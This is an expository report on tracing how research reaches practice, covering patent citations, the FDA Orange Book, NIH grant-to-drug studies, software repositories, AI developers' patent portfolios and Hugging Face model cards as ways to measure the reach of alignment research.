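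All four methods would still miss some uses. Castellano's paper led the battery engineers to avoid a material that would have failed, so the firm had no reason to mention the material, or any term for it, in the patent. A similarity search might return the paper along with hundreds of others on batteries. Castellano is not an inventor on the patent, and a citation chain would reach the paper only if a patent the firm cites happened to cite it. Usually the only way to learn about an abandoned approach is to ask the engineers.

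| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Typical false link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused terms | Uncited use of a discovery that has its own name | Papers that introduced no new term | A term that has become an ordinary word |
| Language similarity | Uncited papers on the same subject as the patent | Tools and methods from other subjects, and papers without an abstract | Two teams that worked on the same problem independently |
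| Patent-paper pairs | Patents by the paper's own authors | Use by anyone else | Different people with the same name |
| Citation chains | Influence that passed through other patents or papers | Uses with no citation at some step | A long chain in which each link passed on something different, or nothing |

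## Following the link from patents to products and professional practice

All the links so far end at a patent, which may not lead to a product. The battery firm whose patent cites Brandt might never sell a battery with the new coating. It might instead license the patent, keep it to block a rival, or let it lapse. Many products have no patent, while others can fall under hundreds, and a single patent can cover dozens of products. A funder who wants to know whether research reached patients or customers also needs to link the patent to something people buy or do.

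Most industries have no record linking patents to products. Medicines in the United States are the main exception, so much of what economists know about how papers lead to products comes from them.

### The register of drug patents

Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States has to tell the agency about its patents on the drug's active ingredient, formulation and approved uses. The FDA lists these patents next to the drug in *Approved Drug Products with Therapeutic Equivalence Evaluations*, commonly called the Orange Book.

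The company writes the list itself, and anyone who wants to sell a cheaper generic copy must deal with every patent on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Patent Listing in FDA's Orange Book*, if the generic maker challenges a listed patent and the company sues in time, the FDA cannot approve the copy for 30 months unless a court settles the dispute sooner. An unlisted patent does not trigger this delay, so the company has a strong reason to leave nothing out.

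The same incentive encourages companies to list too many patents, and the FDA does not check whether the patents they list qualify. Between November 2023 and May 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, challenged about 600 listings as improper, many of them for devices such as inhalers and injectors. Companies have since removed several hundred patents.

The register also has gaps. Durvasula, Hemphill and colleagues (2022), in *The NBER Orange Book Dataset*, compared the register with other records and found that about 60 per cent of drug patents were not in it. Some are missing because the rules exclude patents on packaging and manufacturing processes. Most of the important patents are there, including about 92 per cent of those that companies and generic makers had fought over in court. But if a company learned from a paper how to make its drug cheaply, the paper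 would probably be cited in a process patent, so the register would not link it to the drug.

A larger gap is in the data on biologics, which are drugs derived from living organisms, such as antibodies and vaccines. They are listed in a separate register with much less patent information. *The government and pharmaceutical innovation* (Sampat, 2020) notes that biologics make up a large share of the best-selling drugs, and suggests filling the gap with court cases, other countries' registers, or the FDA's records of patents whose term it helped extend. Historical studies also need old editions of the Orange Book, because the current one drops patents when they expire. Durvasula and colleagues digitised the editions from 1985 to 2016.

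### From a grant to a drug

With the register in hand, an analyst can trace public money all the way to a medicine. Li, Azoulay and Sampat, in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, did this for 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. This is the 2017 study that Marx and Fuegi later repeated with in-text citations. It joins four sets of records, and one of its own examples shows how:

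1. **Grant to paper.** The NIH asks researchers to acknowledge their grant in any resulting publication, and PubMed stores the grant number. A 1990 paper in *Science* on protein sequences acknowledged grant AI-15706, which supported Robert Sauer's laboratory at MIT.
2. **Paper to funding period.** The NIH had renewed Sauer's grant several times, and the paper did not specify which award had paid for it. Li and colleagues chose the latest award from the five years before publication, which began in 1987.
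3. **Paper to patent.** Their program compared the references on patents' front pages with PubMed and accepted a match if four details agreed. It found the paper on a patent belonging to the company Human Genome Sciences.
4. **Patent to drug.** They looked up patent numbers in current and archived editions of the Orange Book.

At step 3, they counted only patents that belonged to companies, which kept out universities' patents on their own discoveries.

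Each step can introduce errors. Scientists who hope to renew a grant have a reason to credit it with papers funded from other sources. In a check of 314 references from patents on neurology drugs, the matching program missed 8 per cent and wrongly matched just under 3 per cent.

Only 5 per cent of the grants led to a paper cited by a patent on a marketed drug, while 31 per cent led to a paper cited by a company's life science patent of any kind. Li and colleagues also counted direct links, where the patent acknowledges the grant. They found that 8.4 per cent of grants had a direct link to a patent, and under 1 per cent had a direct link to a patent on a marketed drug.

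Most of the drop is unsurprising, since fewer than 2 per cent of the life science patents in the study belonged to a marketed drug. The other 95 per cent of grants may still have been useful to medicine. The patents ran only to 2012, so a grant from 2007 had five years to be linked to a patent. The Orange Book also leaves out biologics and surgical devices, so grants that improved only those would not be counted.

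### Starting from the drug instead

The percentages are much larger if one starts with drugs and traces them back to research. Sampat (2015), in *What are the roles of the public and private sectors*, presents the results of a 2011 study with Frank Lichtenberg on new drugs that the FDA approved between 1988 and 2005. For 379 drugs, they checked the patents in the Orange Book for two kinds of public contribution. A contribution was direct if a public research institution owned one of the patents or a patent acknowledged government funding, and indirect if a patent cited a publicly funded paper or patent.

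By these definitions, 9 per cent of the drugs had a direct link and 48 per cent an indirect one. Some people treat FDA priority review as a mark of the most innovative drugs. Among the drugs that received it, 17 per cent had a direct link and 65 per cent an indirect one, compared with 3 and 36 per cent for the rest.

The 48 per cent is a share of drugs and the 5 per cent from the grant study is a share of grants, so both can be true. There are hundreds of thousands of grants and only a few hundred new drugs, and each drug has about three listed patents, which may cite many papers. About half of the drugs can therefore have a link to some publicly funded research even though most grants have no link to any drug. Public research looks more important when measured by the share of drugs, so its advocates and sceptics will tend to quote different figures.

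Direct links are probably undercounted, because universities are supposed to state in a patent that the government funded the work, but some forget or add the statement later in a correction that most databases don't include. The measured share of drugs with a direct link has still been stable. Sampat (2024) found that 9 per cent of 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022 had a public-sector patent.

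Sampat's 2020 review gives a good reason to doubt that public laboratories often discover a drug's active ingredient without patenting it. If a public laboratory had already published the ingredient, that publication would be prior art, and generic makers would use it to overturn the company's patent. They have a strong incentive to do this, yet Sampat knows of few such cases. The argument doesn't cover other key work, such as discovering which protein a drug should target, because a company could still patent a molecule that targets it.

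### How much a link to "at least one" paper shows

In 2025 Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat used the drug chain to study a proposed cut to the NIH's budget. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used old peer-review scores to identify the lowest-ranked 40 per cent of grants from 1980 to 2007, which a smaller NIH would presumably not have funded. They called these grants "at risk" and looked for links between them and newer drugs.

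MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports results for 557 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2023. Of these, 59.4 per cent had a patent that cited at least one NIH-funded paper, and 51.4 per cent had a patent that cited a paper from an at-risk grant.

Nearly nine in ten of the drugs with any link to the NIH also had a link to an at-risk grant, even though those grants were a minority. We would expect this when patents cite many papers and a single citation is enough to count as a link. If at-risk grants paid for 30 per cent of NIH papers and a drug's patents cited ten NIH papers at random, the chance that at least one came from an at-risk grant would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. When the researchers instead required at least a quarter of a patent's citations to go to at-risk research, the share of drugs that counted as linked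 fell from 51.4 to 11.7 per cent.

Improper listings in the Orange Book add to this problem, because every extra patent brings more references and another chance of a link. Sampat suggests using only the patent on the active ingredient, which is usually the main one.

The researchers wrote that a citation does not mean the drug "could never have been developed in its absence". Some coverage was less careful. A radio station reported that more than half of the drugs "used" research that would probably not have happened under a smaller budget. But another funder might have paid for some of that research.

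### Papers about a drug and its target

Citations miss much of the research behind a drug, so Cleary, Beierlein and colleagues (2018) did not use them in *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016*. They searched PubMed for the names of 210 new drugs and their biological targets (the molecules in the body that the drugs act on), then checked which of the resulting papers had NIH funding. All 210 drugs had NIH-funded papers on the drug or its target, and the grants involved came to more than $100 billion.

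Research on drug targets is worth including. The leukaemia drug Gleevec works by blocking a cancer-causing protein, and federally funded research helped scientists understand how to attack that protein. A company that benefits from decades of such work may cite very little of it.

But it was almost inevitable that all 210 drugs would have a link. The search returned about two million papers, or roughly 10,000 per drug, and the NIH had helped fund 29 per cent of them. Even if each drug had only 20 papers and the funding were spread at random, the chance that none of a given drug's papers had NIH support would be 0.71²⁰, or about one in a thousand. The search also counted papers without evidence that anyone at the company had seen them.

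Timing is a further weakness. Ledley and Cleary (2023), in *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs approved*, used a version of the same method that counted papers published up to the date of a drug's approval. By then the company had spent years testing a molecule it had already chosen. Papers from those years may have helped with the trials, but they can't have led to the drug's discovery. An earlier cut-off, such as the date of the first patent application, would better identify the papers that could have led to it.

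Ledley and Cleary also combined this method with patent records. The NIH projects behind the papers had produced 22,360 patents, but only 119 of these protected drugs in the study. Those 119 patents covered 34 of the 313 drugs, or about 11 per cent, close to Sampat's figure for direct links.

| Starting point | What counts as a link | Share linked |
|---|---|---|
| 365,380 NIH grants | A company's drug patent cites a paper from the grant | 5% |
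| 379 drugs | Public research produced one of the drug's patents | 9% |
| 379 drugs | One of the drug's patents cites public research | 48% |
| 557 drugs | One of the drug's patents cites an NIH-funded paper | 59% |
| 210 drugs | The NIH funded a paper about the drug or its target | 100% |

The rows cover different years, but their figures differ mostly because they use different definitions. A claim that public research "contributed to" some share of new drugs is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

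### Products without a register

Outside medicine, the closest equivalent to the Orange Book is the patent number marked on a product. In the United States, patent owners who sell a product without marking it generally can't collect damages for infringement before the infringer received a warning. Since 2011, owners have been able to use virtual marking, which means printing a web address on the product and listing the patents there. Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues have used these web pages to link patents to products. Durvasula and colleagues name this work as the exception to the general lack of straightforward links outside medicine.

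Patent owners write these pages, usually with a lawyer, to protect future claims for damages. The pages are optional, so firms that don't expect to sue have little reason to write them. The marking rule also doesn't apply to method patents, and a firm that uses an invention only inside its own factory has no product to mark. Some pages list many patents for a whole range of products, which makes it hard to tell which patent covers which product.

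When firms publish no list, an analyst can compare the words of a patent with descriptions of the same firm's products. David Argente, Salomé Baslandze and colleagues did this in *Patents to Products*, a 2020 study of consumer goods such as food and household supplies. They used shop sales records and matched each firm's patents to categories of its products. For example, a patent on a new detergent formula would be matched to the firm's detergents. These links depend on the analyst's choice of words and categories, and they don't show which detergent contains the invention, or whether any does.

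Firms that patented more later introduced more new products. But at least half of the product innovation in the study came from firms that had never patented anything, and no method that starts from patents can connect those firms' products to a paper. Consumer goods are an unfavourable case for such methods, since a new flavour of yoghurt seldom needs a patent or a scientific paper. Coverage is much higher in medicine, where Durvasula and colleagues found that about 96 per cent of the most innovative small-molecule drugs had at least one patent or other legal protection on record. Most industries probably fall between these two, so an analyst should check how many of an industry's products are patented before treating patents as a sample of what it makes.

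### Clinical guidelines

Research can also change what professionals do without first leading to a patent or a product. In medicine, panels of specialists write guidelines on how to treat a condition. They want to persuade other doctors that a treatment works, so they cite the trials that support their recommendations, which makes a guideline's references quite different from a patent's.

Those reasons also determine which research the guidelines leave out. In a study published in 2000, Jonathan Grant and colleagues examined the papers cited in 15 British guidelines. The papers' median age was eight years, and the guidelines did not cite basic research. A laboratory discovery may have made a treatment possible, but once a trial has tested the treatment, the panel does not need to cite the discovery. An analyst can recover some of this earlier work by following the references in the trial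 papers, but as in any citation chain, the connection becomes less certain with each step.

A guideline is also only advice, so showing that practice changed requires comparing prescriptions or medical records from before and after the guideline was published.

### Asking firms which products needed research

The economist Edwin Mansfield took a more direct approach in *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991). He surveyed 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. Executives estimated how many of these their firm could not have developed without substantial delay if no academic research had been done in the previous 15 years.

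The answer was about 11 per cent of new products and 9 per cent of new processes. In the drug industry it was 27 per cent of new products. In a second survey, covering the late 1980s and early 1990s, the overall figures were 15 per cent of new products and 11 per cent of new processes.

Unusually, Mansfield asked executives whether their firms' products depended on research. Patent citations can't show this dependence, and the question also covers unpatented products. But the answers are executives' guesses about what would have happened without the research. An executive may know that the firm hired a professor without knowing that an engineer took a crucial idea from a textbook. The survey covered only large firms, and its 15-year limit leaves out older science. It also didn't connect products to individual papers, so it can be used to check a dataset of links but can't replace one.

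The Carnegie Mellon survey of research managers offers such a check for drugs. Sampat's 2020 review reports that 41 per cent of the industry's research projects had used findings from public research, 35 per cent had used its instruments and techniques, and 12 per cent had built on a prototype. The figure for findings is close to the 48 per cent of drugs with an indirect link, and the figure for prototypes is close to the 9 per cent with a direct one. This is mildly reassuring, although the survey counted projects rather than approved drugs and the agreement may be partly luck. The use of instruments and techniques is harder to trace in patents.

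### Software that cites or implements papers

Much research reaches practice as software. Programmers usually keep a project's code in a repository, an online folder that records every change. Some repositories contain references to papers, which programmers add to explain a method, give credit or tell users what to cite. No law or editor requires these references, and a programmer can implement an algorithm from a paper without mentioning the paper.

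Mockus (2026), in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, combined a nearly complete copy of the world's public code with two large catalogues of papers. The combined data contain 71.1 million links, most of which connect one software project to another. About 2.4 million run from a project to a paper. Mockus found these by looking for DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to papers, so a project that gives only a paper's title would have no link to that paper.

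Of 18,247 scientific software repositories, 37.6 per cent cited at least one paper or were named in one. This share is low for software written for science, which suggests that many uses of papers go unrecorded.

The papers cited by the most repositories were mostly announcements of tools. Papers on nf-core and MultiQC, which biologists use to organise and summarise their analyses, ranked highest, with 55 repositories each. The paper on SAMtools, a program for handling genetic data, had over 53,000 citations from other papers but appeared in only 29 repositories. Mockus takes this as a sign that citations from repositories and citations from papers measure different kinds of influence.

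A simpler explanation for part of it may be that many projects started from a shared template with a standard list of references. This seems likely because the six leading papers describe tools that people commonly use together, and their totals all lie between 43 and 55. One applicant's list seems to have produced thousands of patent citations to papers on oxide semiconductors in much the same way. If the projects did share a template, counting development teams would be better than counting repositories.

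Some repositories cite papers without using them. One cited 9,395 papers because it was a catalogue of studies. Mockus excluded a repository as a catalogue if it cited at least 300 papers, no other scientific repository cited at least 95 per cent of those papers, and it had at least twice as many references as recorded changes to the code. This rule removed only five repositories, but they would otherwise have dominated a ranking of the software that draws most on research.

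The dataset did worse in the other direction, linking papers to the software they use. Mockus tested these links on a collection of articles in which people had marked every mention of software by hand. Sixty-five of the articles mentioned an open-source tool, and the dataset had the right link for none of them. The annotators had read the methods sections, where scientists usually name their tools, while the dataset drew on abstracts, reference lists and web pages. Anyone building a similar dataset should run this kind of test early, because a dataset with 71 million links can look more complete than it is.

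Dependencies between software projects are stronger evidence. If a project imports a package, its programmers have chosen to use that package's code, whatever they cite. Mockus counted 12,864 projects that depend on PyTorch, a machine-learning package. In principle, one can trace a paper to the package it introduced and then to every project that depends on that package. But the programmers of those projects may never have opened the paper, and a package may be popular more because of good documentation than because of the paper's idea. In Mockus's main sample, the number of projects that depended on a package correlated only weakly (about 0.13) with citations to the package's paper.

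Another approach is to compare trends in research and practice instead of tracing individual links. For *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) collected 802 publications and 33,319 repositories on the protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other tools and data that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Papers and repositories began to grow rapidly within a month of each other, and both peaked in March 2026. Both were responding to the same release, so neither need have influenced the other. Similar timing is poor evidence that research shaped practice, especially in a field where companies often release a technology before academics study it.

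### Why the chain works for drugs

In *Taking Stock*, Sampat describes biomedicine as perhaps the best setting for research on science funding, because public records connect grants, papers, patents and drugs. Three features of the drug chain make these connections possible, and each of the other records lacks at least one of them.

The register is compulsory, so a company can't list only the drugs that make it look scientific, and an analyst can work out what share of all small-molecule drugs has a link. Virtual marking and software references cover only the firms and programmers who choose to keep good records, and the share among them may be quite different from the share among everyone else. Companies also lose money if they leave an important patent off the register, and generic drug makers and the Federal Trade Commission have reasons to object to patents that don't belong there.

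Each drug also has a stable identity. The FDA approves an active ingredient under a numbered application, and the same number appears in every edition of the Orange Book, so analysts can be sure they are studying the same drug. Software is harder to identify. Mockus compared two ways of linking the same software mentions to repositories and found that they agreed on only 30.5 per cent of the links. They often disagreed because the address in a paper was not the package's official home. Consumer products are even harder to identify, since a manufacturer can change a recipe without changing the name.

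Finally, the law requires companies to tell the FDA about their patents and patent applicants to tell the patent office about prior art. The duty to the patent office has gaps, but it gives applicants a reason to name papers they would otherwise have no reason to mention. Guideline panels cite papers by professional custom, and programmers cite them voluntarily.

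## Trying patent links on alignment research

To trace alignment research the way economists trace drug research, an analyst would need patents that cite alignment papers and a way to connect those patents to AI systems that people use. The leading AI developers own patents, but few of them concern alignment, and some companies may have none that do, depending on what counts as alignment.

### AI patents in general

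AI patents in general are plentiful. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model on hand-labelled patents to identify those about AI, with 97.0 per cent precision and 91.3 per cent recall. They applied it to US patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and Chinese patents granted from 2010 to 2023. AI patenting grew rapidly in both countries, and China has overtaken the United States in annual numbers. Patents in each country also cite work from the other, though Chinese inventors rely more on US work than US inventors do on Chinese work. Patents are therefore a usable record for questions about AI as a whole.

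AI patents mostly record the work of companies other than the best-known model developers. WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* (2026) counts 37,808 generative AI inventions for 2025, twice as many as the year before. The top three owners were the investment group SoftBank, the internet company Tencent and the insurer Ping An. Google came seventh, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top ten. According to data from the firm IFI Claims, reported in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), Google filed 671 US applications in 2025, Microsoft 585, OpenAI 27 and Anthropic 7. DeepSeek and xAI filed none.

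### OpenAI's portfolio

The patent advisory firm PatentVest read all of OpenAI's published patents and applications and counted 69 patent families (*What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?*, 2026). OpenAI filed 49 of these, the earliest in mid-2022, and acquired the other 20 by buying a chip startup and a database company. PatentVest concludes that OpenAI patents its products, and not its model architecture, pre-training or alignment methods. For example, OpenAI applied to patent its Canvas writing tool three days before launching it, and its video generator Sora the day before announcing it.

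The number 69 is a little misleading because PatentVest lists the US and international applications for the same screen-control tool as separate families. PatentVest estimates that the portfolio contains about 35 distinct inventions, though this estimate seems to cover only OpenAI's own 49 filings.

PatentVest's conclusion is also too sweeping. Its own list includes three patents on training methods: one on "contrastive pre-training" for a search tool, one on the Whisper speech recogniser, and one on training a model to operate a computer by learning from unlabelled video. But the list has no patent on how OpenAI trains its main chat models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for giving answers that people prefer. PatentVest also worked mostly from the patents' descriptions, not their claims, so its list shows what OpenAI says it built, which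 may be more than OpenAI can stop others from copying.

### Anthropic and purchased patents

Anthropic has bought nearly all of its patents. *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025), by the patent consultancy Lumenci, counts 61 patents in 18 families as of September 2025, 60 of which Anthropic had acquired. PatentVest also attributes only about one family to Anthropic itself, which covers an agent that operates software.

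That is hard to reconcile with IFI's count of seven applications in 2025 alone. Some of the seven may be follow-up applications on inventions that Anthropic bought, and others may have become public too late for the other two counts. Companies planning to sell shares to the public usually describe their intellectual property to investors, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, is an obvious place to look for a more recent account.

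Purchased patents can put false links into a dataset. Anthropic's oldest patent families came from IBM and date from 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. If one of them cites a paper, a dataset that assigns patents to their current owner will record Anthropic as a user of that paper. Assigning patents to their original applicant avoids this error.

Companies also have reasons to own patents that have little to do with research. In 2026 Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the drug company Genentech founded the Shared AI License Foundation, according to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first ever patent licensing group*. Its members license each other's patents on large AI models and related software. *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes the foundation's aim as greater freedom to operate. A company might buy patents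 for this legal safety without its engineers reading them.

### Google DeepMind does patent training methods

PatentVest generalizes from OpenAI and Anthropic to argue that leading AI developers leave their science unpatented. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a clear exception. IPqwery's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a page in a commercial patent index, lists 418 entries for the company. The index classes 167 of them under learning methods and 166 under neural network architecture, and some may be in both classes.

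Two patent applications published in December 2025 are fairly close to alignment research. One covers a way to fine-tune a model by repeatedly training several copies and averaging them, and has "rewarded policy" in its title. The other covers training a model on several objectives at once, at least two of which are rewards. RLHF also trains models with rewards, so a developer could use either method to make a model more helpful or less harmful. But the abstracts don't specify what the rewards measure, and the methods could serve many other purposes.

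The figure of 418 also needs some care. The index labels 410 of the entries "registered / in force", but 409 are international applications, which are requests for patents, not granted patents. Several recent entries also name a second owner, GDM Holding LLC, so a search for DeepMind's name alone may miss some of the laboratory's patents.

### Why alignment methods go unpatented

PatentVest gives two reasons for the gaps in OpenAI's patent portfolio and warns that another kind of gap may not be real. It inferred these points from the portfolio rather than getting them from OpenAI.

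The first reason is early publication. OpenAI published its work on RLHF without patenting it, so the work is now prior art even against OpenAI's own later patent applications. OpenAI still had 12 months after publication to file in the United States, although PatentVest writes that publication permanently bars a later patent. Early publication also can't explain why OpenAI didn't file first and publish afterwards, as it did with Sora. OpenAI must have either decided that a patent on RLHF wasn't worth having or not thought about patents at all, since it filed none of its own before 2022.

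The second reason is secrecy. Competitors can't see how OpenAI trains its models, so OpenAI can protect a training method by keeping it secret, whereas a patent would make it public. OpenAI would also struggle to find out whether a rival was infringing such a patent. A patent on a ChatGPT feature gives OpenAI some protection, because competitors can see the feature and copy it. This explanation is plausible, but DeepMind faces the same incentives and still patents training methods, so company policy must matter too.

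One gap may only reflect the delay before applications are published. The patent office generally keeps an application secret for about 18 months after the first filing, so in July 2026 PatentVest could see little that OpenAI had filed since early 2025. The same delay affects IFI's figures for 2025. Most applications first filed in the second half of that year were still secret when Axios reported the figures, so the figures either are incomplete or count applications by year of publication.

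Much alignment research also produces nothing to patent. A paper may show that a common training method makes models flatter their users, or that a popular safety test misses a kind of deception. These are findings rather than inventions, and US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas. Like Castellano's battery paper, such work may change what engineers do without giving them anything to patent.

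### One paper, one patent application and one product

One piece of OpenAI's safety work did lead to a paper, a patent application and a product, so it can serve as a test of the whole chain. In August 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced a free service that checks text for content that is sexual, hateful or violent, or that promotes self-harm. A technical paper released at the same time describes how to define the categories, label examples, find rare cases for people to label, and keep the model from learning misleading shortcuts.

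Application US2024362421A1 covers a classifier for the same four kinds of content. According to PatentVest, it describes a training process that repeatedly cleans its own data and a check for models that react too strongly to a single loaded word. This is close enough to the paper that the two are probably a patent-paper pair. Comparing the inventors' names with the paper's authors would help confirm this. The patent office published the application in 2024, as its number indicates, so with the usual delay OpenAI would have first filed it between mid-2022 and mid-2023. That is either before the paper came out or within the 12 months afterward that US law allows. Even if confirmed, the pair would show only that OpenAI disclosed the same work twice.

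PatentVest connects the application to the moderation service because the descriptions match. AI has no equivalent of the Orange Book, so this link is an outsider's judgement. The letter A in the document's number shows that it is a published application, not a granted patent.

The link from the paper to the product is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on the patent. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the service's documentation, refers readers to the 2022 paper for how OpenAI generates and labels training data, which rival tool it uses for comparison, and how it reduces bias against demographic groups. This is better evidence of use than most patent citations provide, because the documentation names the parts of the work to which the paper applies.

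Even so, the service now uses a different model from the one in the paper. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a replacement built on GPT-4o, a later model that can also check images. The documentation describes a similar process for collecting the new model's training data, so the general method seems to still be in use. The evidence on bias is less clear. The documentation reports that adding 69,000 artificial examples raised accuracy on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this result is for an earlier version and doesn't establish that OpenAI trained the current model on the same examples.

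The paper, the application and the product all come from one company. Markov and colleagues announced the paper and the service together, so the first version of the service can't have resulted from someone reading the paper. The 2024 model is a little more informative, because it shows that the method lasted two years and survived a change of underlying model. But a funder who wants to know whether published alignment research reaches companies learns almost nothing from a company using its own work. Li and colleagues left universities' patents out of their grant study for a similar reason, and an analyst who excluded links within a single organisation would count none in this case.

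Other companies did use the service. Inworld, which makes AI characters, used it to keep its characters' conversations suitable for their audiences. But Inworld could have used the product without anyone there knowing about the paper. A citation to the paper in another developer's patent or documentation would be better evidence that the research had spread.

### Does content moderation count as alignment?

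If the service counts as alignment work, OpenAI has filed for at least one alignment patent; otherwise, PatentVest's claim that it has none may be right. Markov and colleagues call the service an example of AI helping with "human supervision of these systems", which is a common aim of alignment research. Developers can use the classifier to check a model's answers and notice when the model is misbehaving, which fits a definition of alignment as making AI systems act as intended and noticing when they don't. Using it to check what users type falls outside that definition, because it catches people who misuse a model that may be working exactly as intended.

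Several other filings in PatentVest's list raise the same problem.

| OpenAI filing | Relevant part | Case for counting it | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | Flags harmful text | It can catch a model's harmful answers | It also screens users, which is ordinary moderation |
| Screen-control tool | Blocks an action if the model's own description of it looks dangerous | It supervises what an AI agent does | It is one safeguard in a filing about operating software |
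| Reactions in chat | Uses a thumbs-up or a heart as training feedback | The model learns from what people like | The filing is mainly about a chat feature |
| Builder for custom assistants | Has a model check each new assistant against company policy | It tests AI systems before release | It polices what customers build |
| Personal-data scrubber | Removes private details from text | It makes AI systems safer to use | It protects privacy and doesn't affect how a model behaves |

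Depending on how strictly an analyst defines an alignment patent, they might count none of these or as many as four or five. PatentVest itself is inconsistent, reporting no patents on alignment methods in one place and "almost nothing on safety and alignment" in another. An analyst should therefore write down the definition before looking at the patents, and have two people apply it separately to see how often they agree.

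### Searching for citations instead of alignment patents

Economists look for patents on any subject that cite a given set of papers, so counting alignment patents is not quite the same test. A patent on a chat interface might cite a paper on RLHF to explain how its model learned to follow instructions, and that citation would count even though the patent isn't about alignment. OpenAI could therefore cite dozens of alignment papers in its patents without having any patents on alignment.

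The better test is to list alignment papers and search for them on the front pages and in the text of AI developers' patents. Marx and Fuegi's release is too old for this, since it runs through 2022 and covers granted patents, so it will contain almost nothing that OpenAI filed itself. PatentVest's counts cover OpenAI's citations to earlier patents by company (Microsoft is first with 96), not its citations to papers. An analyst would have to match the references in recent patents and applications from scratch. Reading all 49 of OpenAI's filings would be quicker than writing a program to do this.

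Larger companies have thousands of AI patents, so one could train a classifier like Fang and colleagues' to pick out those on alignment. But alignment patents are so rare that most of the patents it flagged could be wrong. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 AI patents concern alignment, and a classifier finds 91 of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would return 91 correct patents and 999 wrong ones, a precision of about 8 per cent. Someone could manageably read all 1,090 to find the correct ones, but an automatic count without that check would be unreliable.

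## Linking alignment papers to model cards and system cards

Since few patents concern alignment, an analyst has to use the documents that developers publish with their models. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, and most uploaders attach a short model card. There are more than a million of these cards, so an analyst needs a program to go through them. Companies that keep their models closed publish only a few system cards a year, so a person can read them, even though some run to over 200 pages.

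### How a model card points to a paper

A Hugging Face model card is a text file with a block of labelled information, or metadata, at the top. The uploader can cite a paper by pasting a link, giving its title, or including a BibTeX reference, which has separate fields for author, title and year. The metadata can also contain a tag with the paper's number on arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their work. Hugging Face adds this tag automatically when a card links to an arXiv paper.

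Matching cards to papers is much easier than matching patents to papers, because a link or tag identifies one paper exactly. It is harder to tell why the uploader mentioned the paper. Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, point out that links between papers and models often don't specify a relation. A paper might introduce the model, describe something it depends on, provide a baseline, or only give background. For alignment research, the relation can even be the opposite of what one would expect. For example, a card might cite a paper on how models refuse harmful requests because the developer used it to remove the model's refusals.

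### From a card to a citation graph

Dong, Zhong and Miller (2025), in *ModelTables*, built a pipeline that an alignment dataset could largely reuse. They wanted to test search tools on tables that describe AI models, so they needed to know which models were related, and papers were one way to find out. Leaving out the parts that only concern tables, the pipeline works like this:

1. Collect the cards of about 1.1 million Hugging Face models. About 68 per cent of the cards have some content.
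2. Extract every web link, BibTeX entry and paper title from each card.
3. If a link leads to GitHub, where programmers share code, download the project's introductory page and search that for papers too.
4. Discard one particular paper that Hugging Face's template for new cards links to.
5. Look up the titles in Semantic Scholar, a free catalogue of papers, and keep those that match an entry.
6. Use Semantic Scholar's citation data to find papers that cite each other or share a reference, and treat their models as related.

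Step 4 is easy to overlook, but without it a 2019 article on estimating the carbon emissions of machine learning would look like one of the most widely used papers in AI. The template links to that article, and many uploaders start from the template and never delete the link.

About 60,000 models were left at the end. An alignment dataset could keep more, because it doesn't need the tables that the filters also required. But step 5 might remove too much. About two-thirds of the titles from model cards and one-third of those from GitHub pages matched nothing in Semantic Scholar. Some of these were probably not papers. Others may have been blog posts, which alignment researchers often write instead of papers and which catalogues of papers tend to leave out. Checking a sample of the unmatched titles by hand would be worthwhile.

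Step 6 lets an analyst follow a chain of citations, for example when a card cites only the technical report on its model and that report cites the alignment paper whose method the developers used. The chain should be short, and the rule for linking papers should be strict. When Dong and colleagues counted two papers as related if they shared a single reference, 43 per cent of all pairs of tables in their collection were related. The share fell to 8 per cent when one paper had to cite the other, and to 3 per cent when Semantic Scholar's software also had to class the citation as influential and as concerning methods or results. This last filter suits alignment research best because it removes most citations that only give background, but it relies on the software's prediction of why the author cited the paper.

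Most models on Hugging Face have no particular connection to alignment, so an analyst may also want to pick out those that do. González, Franch and Martínez-Fernández (2026), in *SEMODS*, solved a similar problem for models that help with software engineering. They searched cards, metadata and the abstracts of linked papers for the names of 147 tasks, such as "code generation". One of them labelled 1,346 of the models by hand, and the other two labelled a tenth of these again as a check. They refined their instructions to a language model until its labels agreed almost perfectly with the human ones, tested it on models not used in the refinement, and used it to label the rest. This produced a list of 3,427 models.

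An alignment analyst could follow the same procedure but should leave out the abstracts. Otherwise, a model could count as alignment-related because its card links to an alignment paper, and it would be circular to then report how many alignment-related models cite alignment papers.

### How much the cards cover

Several studies have measured how many models have cards and what the cards contain.

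| Sample | What the researchers looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.86 million models | Any card | 67% |
| 450,000 cards, July 2024 | Any mention of risks | 14% |
| 500 most downloaded open models, January 2026 | Any card | 99.6% |
| The same 500 models | Safety-specific content | 75% |
| 191,375 compact or adapted models, May 2026 | A reference to a paper | 33% |

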